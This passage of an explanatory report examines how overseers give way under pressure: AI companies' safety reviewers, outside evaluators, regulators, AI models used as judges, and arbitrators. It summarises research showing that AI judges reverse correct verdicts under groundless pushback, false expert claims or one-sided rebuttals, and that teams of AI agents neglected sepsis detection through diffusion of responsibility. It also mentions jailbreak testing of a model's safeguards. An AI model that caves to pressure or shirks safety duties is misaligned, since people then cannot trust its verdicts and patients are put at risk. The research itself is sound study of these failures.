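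A hospital could try this with real patients by randomly choosing which AI flags enter the permanent record. Radiologists who defer out of fear should override more of the flags that are left out of the record. But the hospital would have to keep a separate copy of those flags for the researchers, and if a patient's lawyers could demand to see it, the radiologists would have as much to fear as before.

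## Who can challenge the bodies that oversee AI developers?

Unlike a radiologist, who judges an AI system's outputs one at a time, some overseers warn the public that a system is unsafe or decide whether a company may release it at all. They work inside the company, at outside testing organisations or in government. No published study appears to measure how often these overseers give way to pressure. Documented disputes do show who can hurt them and over which decisions, but whether this pressure makes them deferential must mostly be inferred from their incentives.

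### Safety staff inside the company

Large AI developers employ staff to test new models for dangerous abilities and advise on their release, but executives usually make the final decision. At OpenAI, for example, an internal advisory group reviews the test results, and the company's leaders can reject its advice. A reviewer who recommends a delay opposes the people who decide their pay, perhaps while a competitor is about to release something better. They face no such conflict if they approve a model too readily, at least until something goes wrong.

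Several accounts of this pressure on reviewers concern OpenAI. Jan Leike, who had helped lead its research on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Two months later, The Washington Post reported that staff had felt pressed to finish testing the GPT-4o model in about a week, and that the company had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. None of these accounts describes a reviewer approving a model they believed the company should hold back.

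An AI developer's staff can undo a board's decision without going to court. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. A law firm's review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to worries about product safety. But any director thinking of blocking a release now knows that staff can undo that decision too.

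If reviewers pass a dangerous model, the people it harms will usually sue the company. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI and Altman from developing models without third-party guardrails. Lawsuits like this give executives a reason to listen to strict reviewers. They help less if executives worry more about a competitor's launch next week than about a possible lawsuit in two years.

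Some reviewers now have legal protection. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has barred developers of the most advanced models from punishing safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage. It also protects staff who report breaches of the Act, including a large developer's failure to follow its own published safety framework. In the European Union, the general whistleblower law has covered reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026.

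These laws help a reviewer who has found something alarming more than one who wants two more weeks to look, because the second reviewer may have no danger or breach to report. If that reviewer later misses a promotion, it will also be hard to prove why.

### Evaluators who need the developer's permission

Outside evaluators usually need the developer's cooperation to test a model before release. Even the US government's testers, at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, need it. Their testing is voluntary for developers, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank, and they have had early access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models since 2024.

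A developer that dislikes an evaluator's report can leave the evaluator out next time. It may also control what the evaluator publishes. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, disclosed in August 2025 that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report on GPT-5. An evaluator who expects such a review may soften a report before sending it, though the approval requirement doesn't establish that OpenAI softened METR's report.

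Even a small chance of losing access could make an evaluator much more cautious. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an evaluator counts a false alarm or a missed danger as a loss of 1, and losing access as a loss of 5. If every critical report carries a 10% chance of losing access, publishing one adds an expected loss of 0.5 to the risk of being wrong. The evaluator will then publish only when more than 75% sure that the danger is real, instead of the 50% that would apply if its access were secure. If the chance of losing access is 20%, the evaluator has nothing to gain from publishing even when certain.

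An evaluator who wrongly calls a model safe may look foolish within days of its release, because thousands of people start trying to break it. This makes an evaluator's incentives less one-sided than a company reviewer's, at least for dangers that are easy to demonstrate.

Researchers can test the public version of a model without an invitation, but they may have to break the company's terms of service, for example by trying to get round the model's safeguards. The company can then close their accounts or threaten to sue. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposed that companies make two commitments. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith research in the public interest from lawsuits, provided the researchers followed established practices for disclosing security flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect them from losing their accounts.

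The most important condition for Longpre and colleagues is that the company must not be the only judge of a researcher's good faith. At the time, Meta and Anthropic both kept that judgment for themselves. A promise that the company can interpret as it likes gives little protection to a researcher whose findings embarrass the company.

Companies have since adopted narrower schemes. In 2024 Anthropic began inviting selected researchers to look for ways round its safeguards, with rewards of up to $15,000. OpenAI opened a similar programme for biological risks in 2025, but required participants to sign confidentiality agreements. Paying people to find flaws is useful, but the company still chooses the participants, and a confidentiality agreement can stop them from warning anyone else. Even the full proposal would leave early access largely unchanged, because a company can withhold an unreleased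 model without closing an account or suing anyone.

### States that regulate AI companies

A public regulator doesn't depend on a company's goodwill in the same way, but the company can take it to court. In the United States, the federal government may also challenge state AI laws. In a January 2026 memo, the Justice Department created a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge those that conflict with the president's policy of light regulation.

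In April, Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado over a law against discrimination by AI systems. The Justice Department moved to join the suit that month, its first intervention in a case against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, then agreed not to enforce the law against xAI while its request for an injunction was pending. A later bill would drop mandatory bias audits and delay the law until January 2027, in an attempt to address the concerns raised by the lawsuit, according to AI Law Wiki (2026).

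xAI's lawsuit may have given Weiser a welcome excuse to ease off a law he already doubted, rather than making him deferential. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes him as already sceptical of the law, and Colorado had postponed it once before xAI sued.

Minnesota fought to keep its ban on AI tools that add realistic nudity to pictures of people. The ban carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on July 27, 2026, five days before it took effect, again with the Justice Department's support. In September the court refused to suspend the ban. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge relied mainly on xAI's delay in suing and its failure to show irreparable harm. xAI has appealed, so the state could still lose. A ban on fake nudes is also popular and easy to defend, so Minnesota's firmness may not carry over to rules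 about, say, audits.

The prospect of a lawsuit may also discourage agencies from writing rules in the first place. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If an agency drops such a rule because it expects to lose in court, a count of court cases will miss it.

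### The European AI Office

The EU's regulator has broader powers on paper. Since August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose AI models, test the models itself and require developers to restrict or withdraw them. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

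A developer can ask the EU's General Court to annul a binding decision, normally within two months, and can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. Suing doesn't automatically suspend the decision, and it carries some risk for the developer because the judges can raise a fine as well as cut it. The AI Office could face years of litigation against a company with far more money to spend on the case.

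Someone who thinks the office has been too lenient has weaker options. Businesses that build on a model can complain to the office about its developer, and a panel of independent scientists can alert the office to a danger. But EU courts generally let private parties challenge only decisions that are addressed to them or affect them directly and individually, and a member of the public worried about a dangerous model would struggle to meet that test. The theory therefore predicts some leniency. The enforcement powers are only four months old in December 2026, so there is hardly any record to test the prediction against.

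### Suing the developer when the overseer is lenient

Americans who want stricter oversight often sue the developer instead of the overseer. In November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business to freeze development of the most advanced models (Nagle, 2026, *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*). The companies could lose a great deal, but a regulator that had done nothing about those models would lose only some reputation, because it isn't a defendant. By contrast, when xAI objected to strict rules, it sued the official who would enforce them.

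The federal government is trying to block one of these lawsuits against a developer. Mississippi decided that xAI needed no permit for dozens of gas turbines powering a data centre. In April the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI under the Clean Air Act, a federal pollution law that private groups can help enforce. *In boost to Musk, Justice Department seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit* (Daly and Condon, 2026) reports that the Justice Department asked to intervene and have the case dismissed, calling the data centre critical to the economy and the military. In October the department asked the judge to declare that the suit cannot proceed over the government's objection.

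Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026) describes a government filing on which the court had not yet ruled. The case is about air pollution, not what an AI model might do. But the government's constitutional argument that enforcing federal law belongs to the executive branch could apply to other laws that private groups enforce. If the argument succeeds, the public would have one less way to respond to a lenient regulator, while companies could still challenge a strict one.

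### How the Commerce Department forced a withdrawal

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours. The Associated Press's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the order the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI.

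The government was concerned about a reported way to get around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said it could help someone build a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed this, saying that the demonstration Anthropic had seen exposed a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. It added that testers, including some from the American and British governments, had attacked Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before release without finding a method that defeated them broadly. The department lifted the controls on June 30.

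The department wasn't timid, and the law gave it unusual protection from legal challenge. It used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence to export something and takes effect at once. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress that such letters don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, according to S&P Global (2026). The statute reproduced by GovInfo also exempts export controls from the usual provisions on public consultation and judicial review of agency decisions. A company can still argue that the department exceeded its powers, but it can't bring the ordinary claim that a decision was unreasonable.

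Anthropic would still have had grounds to challenge the order. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the order's legal basis "novel and uncertain" because someone who sends a question to a model receives an answer, not the model. The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, but it covered foreigners from every country.

No court decided the question. Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated. A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on June 23 but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Anthropic's reasons for not suing aren't public, but talks were likely to restore its models sooner than a lawsuit, and it will need the government's goodwill when it releases its next model. The department therefore faced little risk of a ruling against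 it during the 18-day ban.

Weak judicial review can't be the whole explanation, though. The same bureau keeps a blacklist of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American goods, and Moloney (2025) notes that courts have only a limited role in reviewing its listing decisions too. Yet by July 2026 the bureau had added nobody to the list since October 2025, its longest pause since 2008. Diplomacy may account for the pause, but weak judicial review evidently isn't enough to make the bureau bold.

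The prospect of litigation also did not stop the government from moving earlier in 2026 to put Anthropic on a separate supply-chain blacklist, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic is fighting that decision in two federal courts, according to Traders Union's *Legion LegalTech challenges U.S. order that cut Anthropic model access*. An administration willing to defend one measure in court might well have issued the June order without any legal cover.

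Another possible explanation, given that quarrel, is that officials wanted to punish Anthropic. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, writes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities, and that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order. But a senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling the vulnerability was to blame (Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). We can't tell from the public evidence which motive mattered more. Officials may also have feared being blamed for a cyberattack. In that case the order fits the theory, because they were strict for fear of being caught out as lenient. If hostility was the main cause, the order is poor evidence of how the government would treat a company it liked.

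The source of the warning may have mattered too. Rozenshtein reports that it apparently came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power. Most outside evaluators need Anthropic more than it needs them, but Amazon is in a much stronger position and could report a flaw with less risk than a small nonprofit, which might have hesitated. This explanation is an inference, since Kessler declined to confirm that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter and said the order rested on the government's own assessment.

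After June, the companies had more reason to fear the overseer. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. An executive order describes the government's reviews of new models as voluntary, but Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal". The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* objects that the government has not published its rules for these reviews, so outsiders can't easily tell a justified restriction from a political one.

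The think tank wants Congress to let courts review any order restricting a model, and Anthropic has also called for a fair and transparent process set out in law. Judicial review would protect a company from having its model withdrawn arbitrarily. But if it covered only restrictions, strict decisions would again be easier to challenge than lenient ones, because nobody could use it to contest a decision to leave a dangerous model available.

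## Do AI models used as judges give way when challenged?

Some overseers are AI models, which researchers call judges in this role. A judge may decide whether a chatbot's reply is safe, which of two answers is better, or what mark an exam script deserves. AI developers use these verdicts to compare models and to train new ones. Often an expert writes a marking scheme for each task and the judge checks the answer against it, according to *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers.

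A good AI judge can match human graders. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and Alshiekh, 2026), models marked a computer vision exam taken by 570 students, which people had already graded twice. The best model was off by an average of 1.64 marks out of 35, while the two human graders differed by 2.61. But a short instruction to be a strict grader disrupted grading by 14 of the 17 open-weight models, three of which stopped giving marks altogether.

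Tests like this measure only the first verdict. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study by researchers at Meta, points out that most judges probably never face an objection. That would change if, for example, a platform let users argue with the model that removed their posts.

### Deference without fear

A model has no career to protect and nobody can sue it, but training can still teach it to give way. Developers commonly ask people which of two answers they prefer, then train the model to produce more answers like the ones people chose. If people prefer answers that agree with them, the model learns to tell users what they want to hear even when it is false, a tendency called sycophancy.

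In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five leading AI assistants. They also found that people's recorded preferences tended to favour answers that matched the user's views over accurate ones, according to *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces the problem to these preferences, which reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then magnifies. Disagreement can displease the user even when it is correct, so lost approval would work like the fixed cost of refusing in the formula for the refusal threshold.

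Early tests asked a model "Are you sure?" after it answered. In a 2023 experiment by Philippe Laban and colleagues, accuracy fell by 5 to 25%. These tests showed that models changed their answers, but not whether they would have chosen differently without a user to please.

### The same argument in two settings

In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) tested whether models respond differently to a rebuttal when it comes from a user as a challenge. They gave eight models multiple-choice questions on logic, medicine, common sense and academic subjects. For each answer, they used the reasoning of another model that had answered differently as the rebuttal. In one setting, the rebuttal came as the user's next message. In the other, the model saw its original answer and the rival answer side by side and had to pick the more accurate one.

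The table shows how often each model dropped an answer that had been correct.

| Model | Rebuttal from the user | Same arguments side by side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 21% | 16% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24% | 13% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28% | 22% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50% | 26% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 67% | 56% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 67% | 36% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80% | 43% |
| Average | 45% | 31% |

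No user is pressing the model when it compares answers side by side, so its choice there is a reasonable stand-in for its own judgment, and a wrong choice is an ordinary mistake. On that reading, deference accounts for about 14 of the 45 percentage points, and weak reasoning for the rest. This estimate is rough because the rebuttal in a conversation is always the last thing the model reads, which might give it extra weight. The difference was also reversed for GPT-4o mini, and for DeepSeek-V3 it was small enough to be chance.

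The tone of a challenge affected the models more than its argument did. Models dropped 76% of their correct answers when the user wrote only that the answer "should be" a different option, compared with 16% when a neutrally worded message asked them to assess that option. Neither message gave a reason. A model might reasonably infer that a user who states an answer so flatly has the answer key, but this inference makes it easy to exploit as a judge.

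### Judges whose verdicts somebody disputes

Kim and Khashabi's study challenged models on their own quiz answers. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on a judge's usual work of deciding which of two chatbot replies is better. Asking again changed 1% of verdicts. Arguing for the other reply reversed 49%, and claiming that outside experts disagreed reversed 74%.

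Where human preferences were available, the judges reversed 45% of their correct verdicts and 54% of their incorrect ones, so they were only slightly better than chance at choosing which to reverse. Of the reversals, 64% moved the judge away from the human preference. That share alone doesn't show capitulation, because the judges had initially agreed with people 68% of the time, so about 68% of random reversals would have been harmful.

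In a second version, the challenger favoured one of the replies regardless of the judge's verdict. The judges reversed only 19% of their verdicts. They switched away from the challenger's favoured reply about as often as they switched to it, which looks more like instability than deference.

*Jagged Judges* used nine more capable models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, though newer ones have since replaced them. The nine models judged, for example, whether a text was toxic or whether an AI had written it. Repeating the question or making trivial changes to it altered 2 to 9% of verdicts. Falsely claiming that three independent reviewers disagreed with the verdict changed about 27% at the first attempt. When another AI model adapted its arguments to the judge's replies, about half of the verdicts had changed by the tenth turn.

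The direction of the change depended on the form of the verdict, so a challenge can produce opposite errors in the same kind of case. Judges that had to choose between two labels, such as "safe" and "unsafe", more often moved to the stricter one, while those using a five-point scale more often became lenient. The researchers' best guess is that a judge can move down a scale one step at a time, whereas changing a two-way choice requires a complete reversal.

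Reasoning before answering may make judges steadier. The three models in the study that did so kept their verdicts most often. Most of the others differ from them in too many ways for a fair comparison, but xAI's Grok 4.1 was tested both with and without reasoning. It kept 81% of its verdicts with reasoning and 65% without.

These rates are probably too high for everyday cases, because the researchers chose difficult ones. On an ordinary sample from one dataset, most types of challenge changed verdicts less often, by 5 to 13 percentage points, but the adaptive persuader changed them about as often as it had in the difficult cases. The study did not test people with the same challenges, so human judges might do no better.

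### A reviewer that hears only from the author

The experiment closest to the arbitrator's situation is *ReviewerToo* (Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues, 2025), which had AI reviewers assess 1,963 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and compared their recommendations with the conference's decisions. An AI agent then wrote rebuttals on behalf of the papers' authors. After reading them, the reviewers became less accurate, mainly because they accepted more papers that the conference had rejected. The accuracy score of one of the best reviewers fell from about 71 to 60 out of 100.

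The challenge here was entirely one-sided, since the author's agent argued for acceptance and nobody argued for rejection. Sahu and colleagues suspect sycophancy. But the rebuttals could also promise improvements, such as extra experiments, and the reviewers may have given credit for work that nobody had done. Human reviewers respond to rebuttals too. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) found that rebuttals mainly affect borderline papers and are more likely to raise scores when they offer evidence.

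### When is giving way right?

A judge that never changed its verdict would be useless for appeals. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), which considers models as legal decision-makers, argues that a judge must be open to persuasion but not unduly so. An overseer should yield to a rebuttal if it is correct.

An objection that gives no reasons is harder to weigh. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) proposes Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, as an ideal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge is 80% sure of its verdict. If the objector disputes 90% of wrong verdicts and only 10% of right ones, the objection should lower the judge's confidence to about 31% (0.08 / 0.26), so the judge should give way. If the objector disputes every unfavourable verdict, as the manufacturer's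 lawyers do in the production-line dispute, the objection carries no information and the judge should remain 80% sure.

A test therefore has to include verdicts that were wrong at first as well as ones that were right. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, calls the share of right answers that a model abandons its cave rate, and the share of wrong answers it repairs its correction rate. A challenge improves accuracy overall only if the share of answers that were right at the outset is below

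correction rate / (correction rate + cave rate).

In Kim and Khashabi's experiment, models abandoned 45% of their right answers after a full rebuttal from the user and corrected 66% of their wrong ones. At those rates, rebuttals improve accuracy only if fewer than about 60% of the original answers are right. The researchers had chosen the answers so that only about half were right, so the rebuttals improved accuracy. At the same rates, a model that was right 80% of the time would abandon 36 right answers in every 100 answers and correct only 13 wrong ones. For Dutta and Moharir's judges, the threshold was about 55%, and they were right 68% of the time, so challenging them made them less accurate.

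Lee's own experiments, on four small models, show that even an objection without reasons can help. One model, Qwen3-4B, was challenged with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When it could write only a few dozen words before settling on an answer, it corrected 12% of its wrong answers and its accuracy fell slightly. When it could write several hundred words, it corrected 43% and its accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points. It also abandoned more of its right answers (14%, up from 8%), so a test that counted only those would have made the longer replies look harmful.

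Training a model to resist groundless challenges can also make it less likely to correct its mistakes. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained small models to keep correct answers under groundless pressure, then tested whether they still corrected wrong answers when shown good evidence. On fact-checking questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave in to pressure 33 percentage points less often after training, but it also corrected itself about 50 points less often. Training for both goals at once worked better, though one model, Qwen3-8B, still failed to improve on both in three of the four sets of questions.

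However, firmness and openness to correction do not always conflict. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) challenged newer models on visual and physical reasoning. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave in to false claims least often but accepted the fewest corrections. Grok 4.6 gave in about as rarely and accepted considerably more corrections. Someone choosing a judge only for its resistance to false claims could therefore have picked Gemini, even though it was less open to correction.

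### When no agent is responsible

AI models can also neglect safety when nobody is pressing them. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks on their own) working alone with teams of nine, all running the same model. The agents had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000. Meeting both goals was impossible, so the agents had to decide which one to sacrifice.

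In the teams, a manager divided the work among eight programmers. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the single agent's software caught 59 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than the team's did. The gap was about 35 points for two other Claude models and 5 or less for the remaining two.

Teams of agents tested the finished software less often than single agents did, so they less often discovered that it was missing patients. They were also less likely to fix the problem once they discovered it, and agents sometimes treated it as another agent's job, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. In a statistical analysis, differences in testing, discovering and fixing accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents. Too little responsibility can therefore weaken oversight, as fear of challenge can, but the remedy is nearly the opposite,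 because these agents needed more reason to treat the outcome as theirs.

Adding reviewers or a group chat did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the software, worked better. That authority may explain the difference, because a reviewer could only approve one piece of work or send it back. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager.

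The evidence is weaker outside the sepsis task. When the agents built a news recommender, teams again did worse on safety, but diffusion of responsibility consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. Anthropic made all the models tested. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, also found that teams pursued business goals more effectively at the expense of ethics.

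The agents in these teams also shared a goal, and none had a reason to contest the safety lead's decisions. A lead who had to reject a colleague's work and then read the colleague's rebuttal would be in the same position as the judges that gave way.

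## Which rules have been used to keep overseers firm?

Developers can retrain an AI judge that gives way too easily. Nobody can retrain an arbitrator or a benefits official in the same way, so lawmakers and courts have tried to change what human overseers have to fear. The formula for the refusal threshold helps to explain what each attempt does:

(B + cD + K) / (2B + (c + a)D).

B is how much the overseer minds being wrong, D is the penalty for an error that is discovered, and K is the trouble that follows every refusal, right or wrong. The chance of discovery is c for a wrongful refusal and a for a wrongful permission. Lowering c, lowering K or raising a makes an overseer firmer. Lowering D can make an overseer either firmer or less firm.

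### Protecting arbitrators from personal liability

Section 29 of the Arbitration Act 1996 protects English arbitrators from lawsuits unless they act in bad faith. Judges have a similar immunity. The official notes to the *Arbitration Act 2025* give two reasons for arbitrators' immunity. It lets them make firm decisions without worrying that a disappointed party will sue them, and it stops the losing party from prolonging the dispute by suing the arbitrator.

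The Law Commission described two gaps in this protection in its *Arbitration Consultation Paper* (2022). Arbitrators could have to pay for an application to remove them, perhaps even a failed one, and they could be liable for losses caused by resigning, such as the extra legal fees of starting again with a replacement. A party could therefore put an arbitrator at financial risk just by demanding their resignation. The Law Commission wanted to remove this "pressure to conform to party demands".

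The costs of a removal application could be out of proportion to the dispute. In *C Ltd v D* (2020), the parties were arbitrating over about €166,000, and the party seeking the arbitrator's removal spent more than £130,000 on its application. The arbitrator resigned, although the judge thought the application would probably have failed. The judge did not order the arbitrator to pay these costs, and called such orders "extremely rare". It isn't clear from the case why the arbitrator resigned, but a person who risked a bill of that size might well resign even with a good chance of winning.

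An arbitrator might have had to pay even after an application failed, so this liability worked like K in the formula. The *Arbitration Act 2025* reduces it by limiting it to cases of bad faith. An arbitrator who resigns is now liable only if somebody shows that the resignation was unreasonable. These rules cover only arbitrations that began on or after August 1, 2025, so it is too early to know whether they have made arbitrators firmer.

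American emergency medicine offers a rough test of a similar protection. Texas, Georgia and South Carolina changed their laws between 2003 and 2005 so that emergency patients generally had to prove gross negligence, which is much harder than proving ordinary carelessness. In a 2014 study, Daniel Waxman and colleagues compared Medicare patients' visits in these states with visits in neighbouring states. Doctors did not order fewer CT or MRI scans or admit fewer patients in any of the three. Charges per visit fell by 3.6% in Georgia but did not fall in the other two. Military doctors, by contrast, ordered noticeably fewer tests for patients who could not sue at all. Perhaps emergency doctors still expected patients to sue and allege gross negligence, just as an angry party can still accuse an arbitrator of bad faith.

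Immunity can even make an overseer who doesn't much mind being wrong less willing to refuse. In the invented example, 90% of wrongful refusals and 10% of wrongful permissions come to light, the penalty D is 10, and the trouble K that follows any refusal is 1. For a conscientious overseer, who minds being wrong at B = 10, removing the penalty lowers the refusal threshold from 67% to 55%. For an overseer with B = 1, it raises the threshold from 92% to 100%, because it removes the small penalty they expected for a wrongful permission but leaves the trouble that follows every refusal.

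Immunity from liability doesn't stop parties from trying to remove an arbitrator. Singapore's law protects arbitrators from liability for negligence, yet SIAC's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 11 challenges to arbitrators at the Singapore International Arbitration Centre in 2025. The centre upheld one and rejected six, and two arbitrators resigned. Some of the challenges may have been justified.

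The main drawback of immunity is that a party harmed by a careless arbitrator can't get compensation from them. Countries disagree about whether the threat of removal can adequately replace compensation. The *Arbitration Consultation Paper* notes that Irish law gives arbitrators full immunity, while Austria and Argentina appear to let parties sue them for breach of contract.

### Telling arbitrators that they may dismiss a hopeless claim

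Summary disposal means deciding a claim or defence without a full hearing because it has no real chance of success. English courts do this routinely, but the 1996 Act did not mention it. The Law Commission thought arbitrators probably had the power anyway, since the Act left procedure to them and required them to avoid unnecessary delay. But people in the field told the Commission that arbitrators avoided summary disposal because they feared a court would find they had denied a party a reasonable opportunity to put its case.

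The 2025 Act therefore states the power expressly. An arbitrator can use it if a party has "no real prospect of succeeding", the test English courts apply. One of the parties has to ask for it, and both must have a chance to comment on the procedure. The parties can agree in advance to exclude it. The Law Commission hoped the new wording would reassure both arbitrators and the foreign courts that may have to enforce their awards. In the formula, this should lower c, or at least the arbitrator's estimate of it.

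Parties have made little use of such rules at the arbitral institutions that adopted them earlier. SIAC has allowed applications for early dismissal since 2016. By the end of 2025 it had received 84, while taking on more than 5,000 new cases of its own. Tribunals allowed 44 of the applications to proceed and granted 18, half of them only in part.

The London Court of International Arbitration (LCIA) has had a similar rule since 2020. Parties made 16 applications under it in 2024, according to Enyo Law's *LCIA publishes 2024 casework report*. Tribunals granted one and rejected eight, and parties withdrew five. Norton Rose Fulbright's *The Casework Report* adds that most applications failed in each of the last four years.

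These figures could mean that arbitrators are still timid, or that most of the applications were weak. A party loses little by applying, so it may apply even when the claim against it is reasonable. Someone would have to read the applications to find out. The rules may also have benefits that the figures miss, for example if a party drops a hopeless claim because it expects an early dismissal. Still, the figures are some evidence against the view that arbitrators lacked only permission to dismiss claims early.

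More institutions are trying it anyway. Pinsent Masons reports that the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), whose rules governed the *China Machine* arbitration, added provisions on early determination to its 2026 rules. They apply to cases that began on or after June 1, according to CMS's *ICC Dispute Resolution Statistics 2025*. The ICC had already told arbitrators in a 2021 guidance note that they could decide hopeless claims quickly, so the new rules again spell out a power that arbitrators already had.

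The Law Commission warned that a desperate defendant might apply for summary disposal just to postpone the full hearing. It stressed that arbitrators can refuse such an application, but refusing also takes some firmness. The new power also doesn't help the arbitrator in the production-line dispute, because a request for three more weeks is neither a claim nor a defence.

### Asking whether a refusal was reasonable

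A court can protect an arbitrator by reviewing procedural decisions less strictly. The Singapore Court of Appeal had this in mind in *China Machine*, where the contractor complained about restricted access to documents and too little time. The judges wanted to tell tribunals which mistakes would endanger an award, and so leave parties less room to abuse due process.

The plant's owners alleged that the contractor had bribed other firms to stop working for them and had physically intimidated workers and suppliers. The tribunal couldn't yet know whether this was true, but it restricted the documents because the possible misuse was serious. Days after agreeing to a timetable, the contractor had also asked the tribunal to bring the main hearing forward by several months, and later that year it wanted more time.

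RF Arbitration's *The Due Process Paranoia* traces the judges' principles to cases in Singapore, England, New York and New Zealand. A party's right to a "full opportunity" to present its case means a reasonable opportunity, which depends on the circumstances. A court should consider only what the tribunal knew at the time, and should not intervene just because it would have decided differently. A party that thinks the procedure is seriously unfair must say so clearly while the tribunal can still do something about it, rather than carry on with the case and complain only after losing. The arbitration lawyer Nandakumar Ponniya thinks that simply reserving one's rights, a common formula in lawyers' letters, is unlikely to be enough.

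Judging refusals by whether they were reasonable lowers c, because a court will let some debatable refusals stand. The duty to object promptly helps in another way. If the manufacturer's lawyers say at once that they can't present their case without the expert's report, the arbitrator can ask why and perhaps offer one week instead of three.

But if lawyers lose the right to complain unless they speak up, they have good reason to object to everything. An arbitrator who receives a formal protest after each ruling may become more nervous, even if the protests have little legal force. The duty to object is also hard on parties with bad lawyers. Nigeria's lawyers defended it poorly in the arbitration over the gas plant, and a party defended that way could easily miss its chance to object to real unfairness.

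There is no good evidence yet that the ruling has made tribunals in Singapore bolder, and a foreign court asked to enforce an award can still apply its own idea of fairness.

Berger and Jensen (2016), in *Due Process Paranoia and the Procedural Judgement Rule*, wanted to give such protection a name and a firmer basis, and they borrowed the idea from company law. Under the "business judgment rule", American courts generally don't second-guess directors who made a decision in good faith, with adequate information and without a conflict of interest, even if the company lost a lot of money. Berger and Jensen's procedural judgment rule would similarly protect an arbitrator's decisions about how to run a case.

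Most courts already behave much like this. CMS's *Twin duties of fairness and efficiency* summarises Berger and Jensen's finding that national courts rarely interfere with procedural decisions, even when tribunals have been robust. The proposed rule would therefore change arbitrators' expectations more than judges' behaviour, and would do little to help an arbitrator who mainly dreads the challenge itself.

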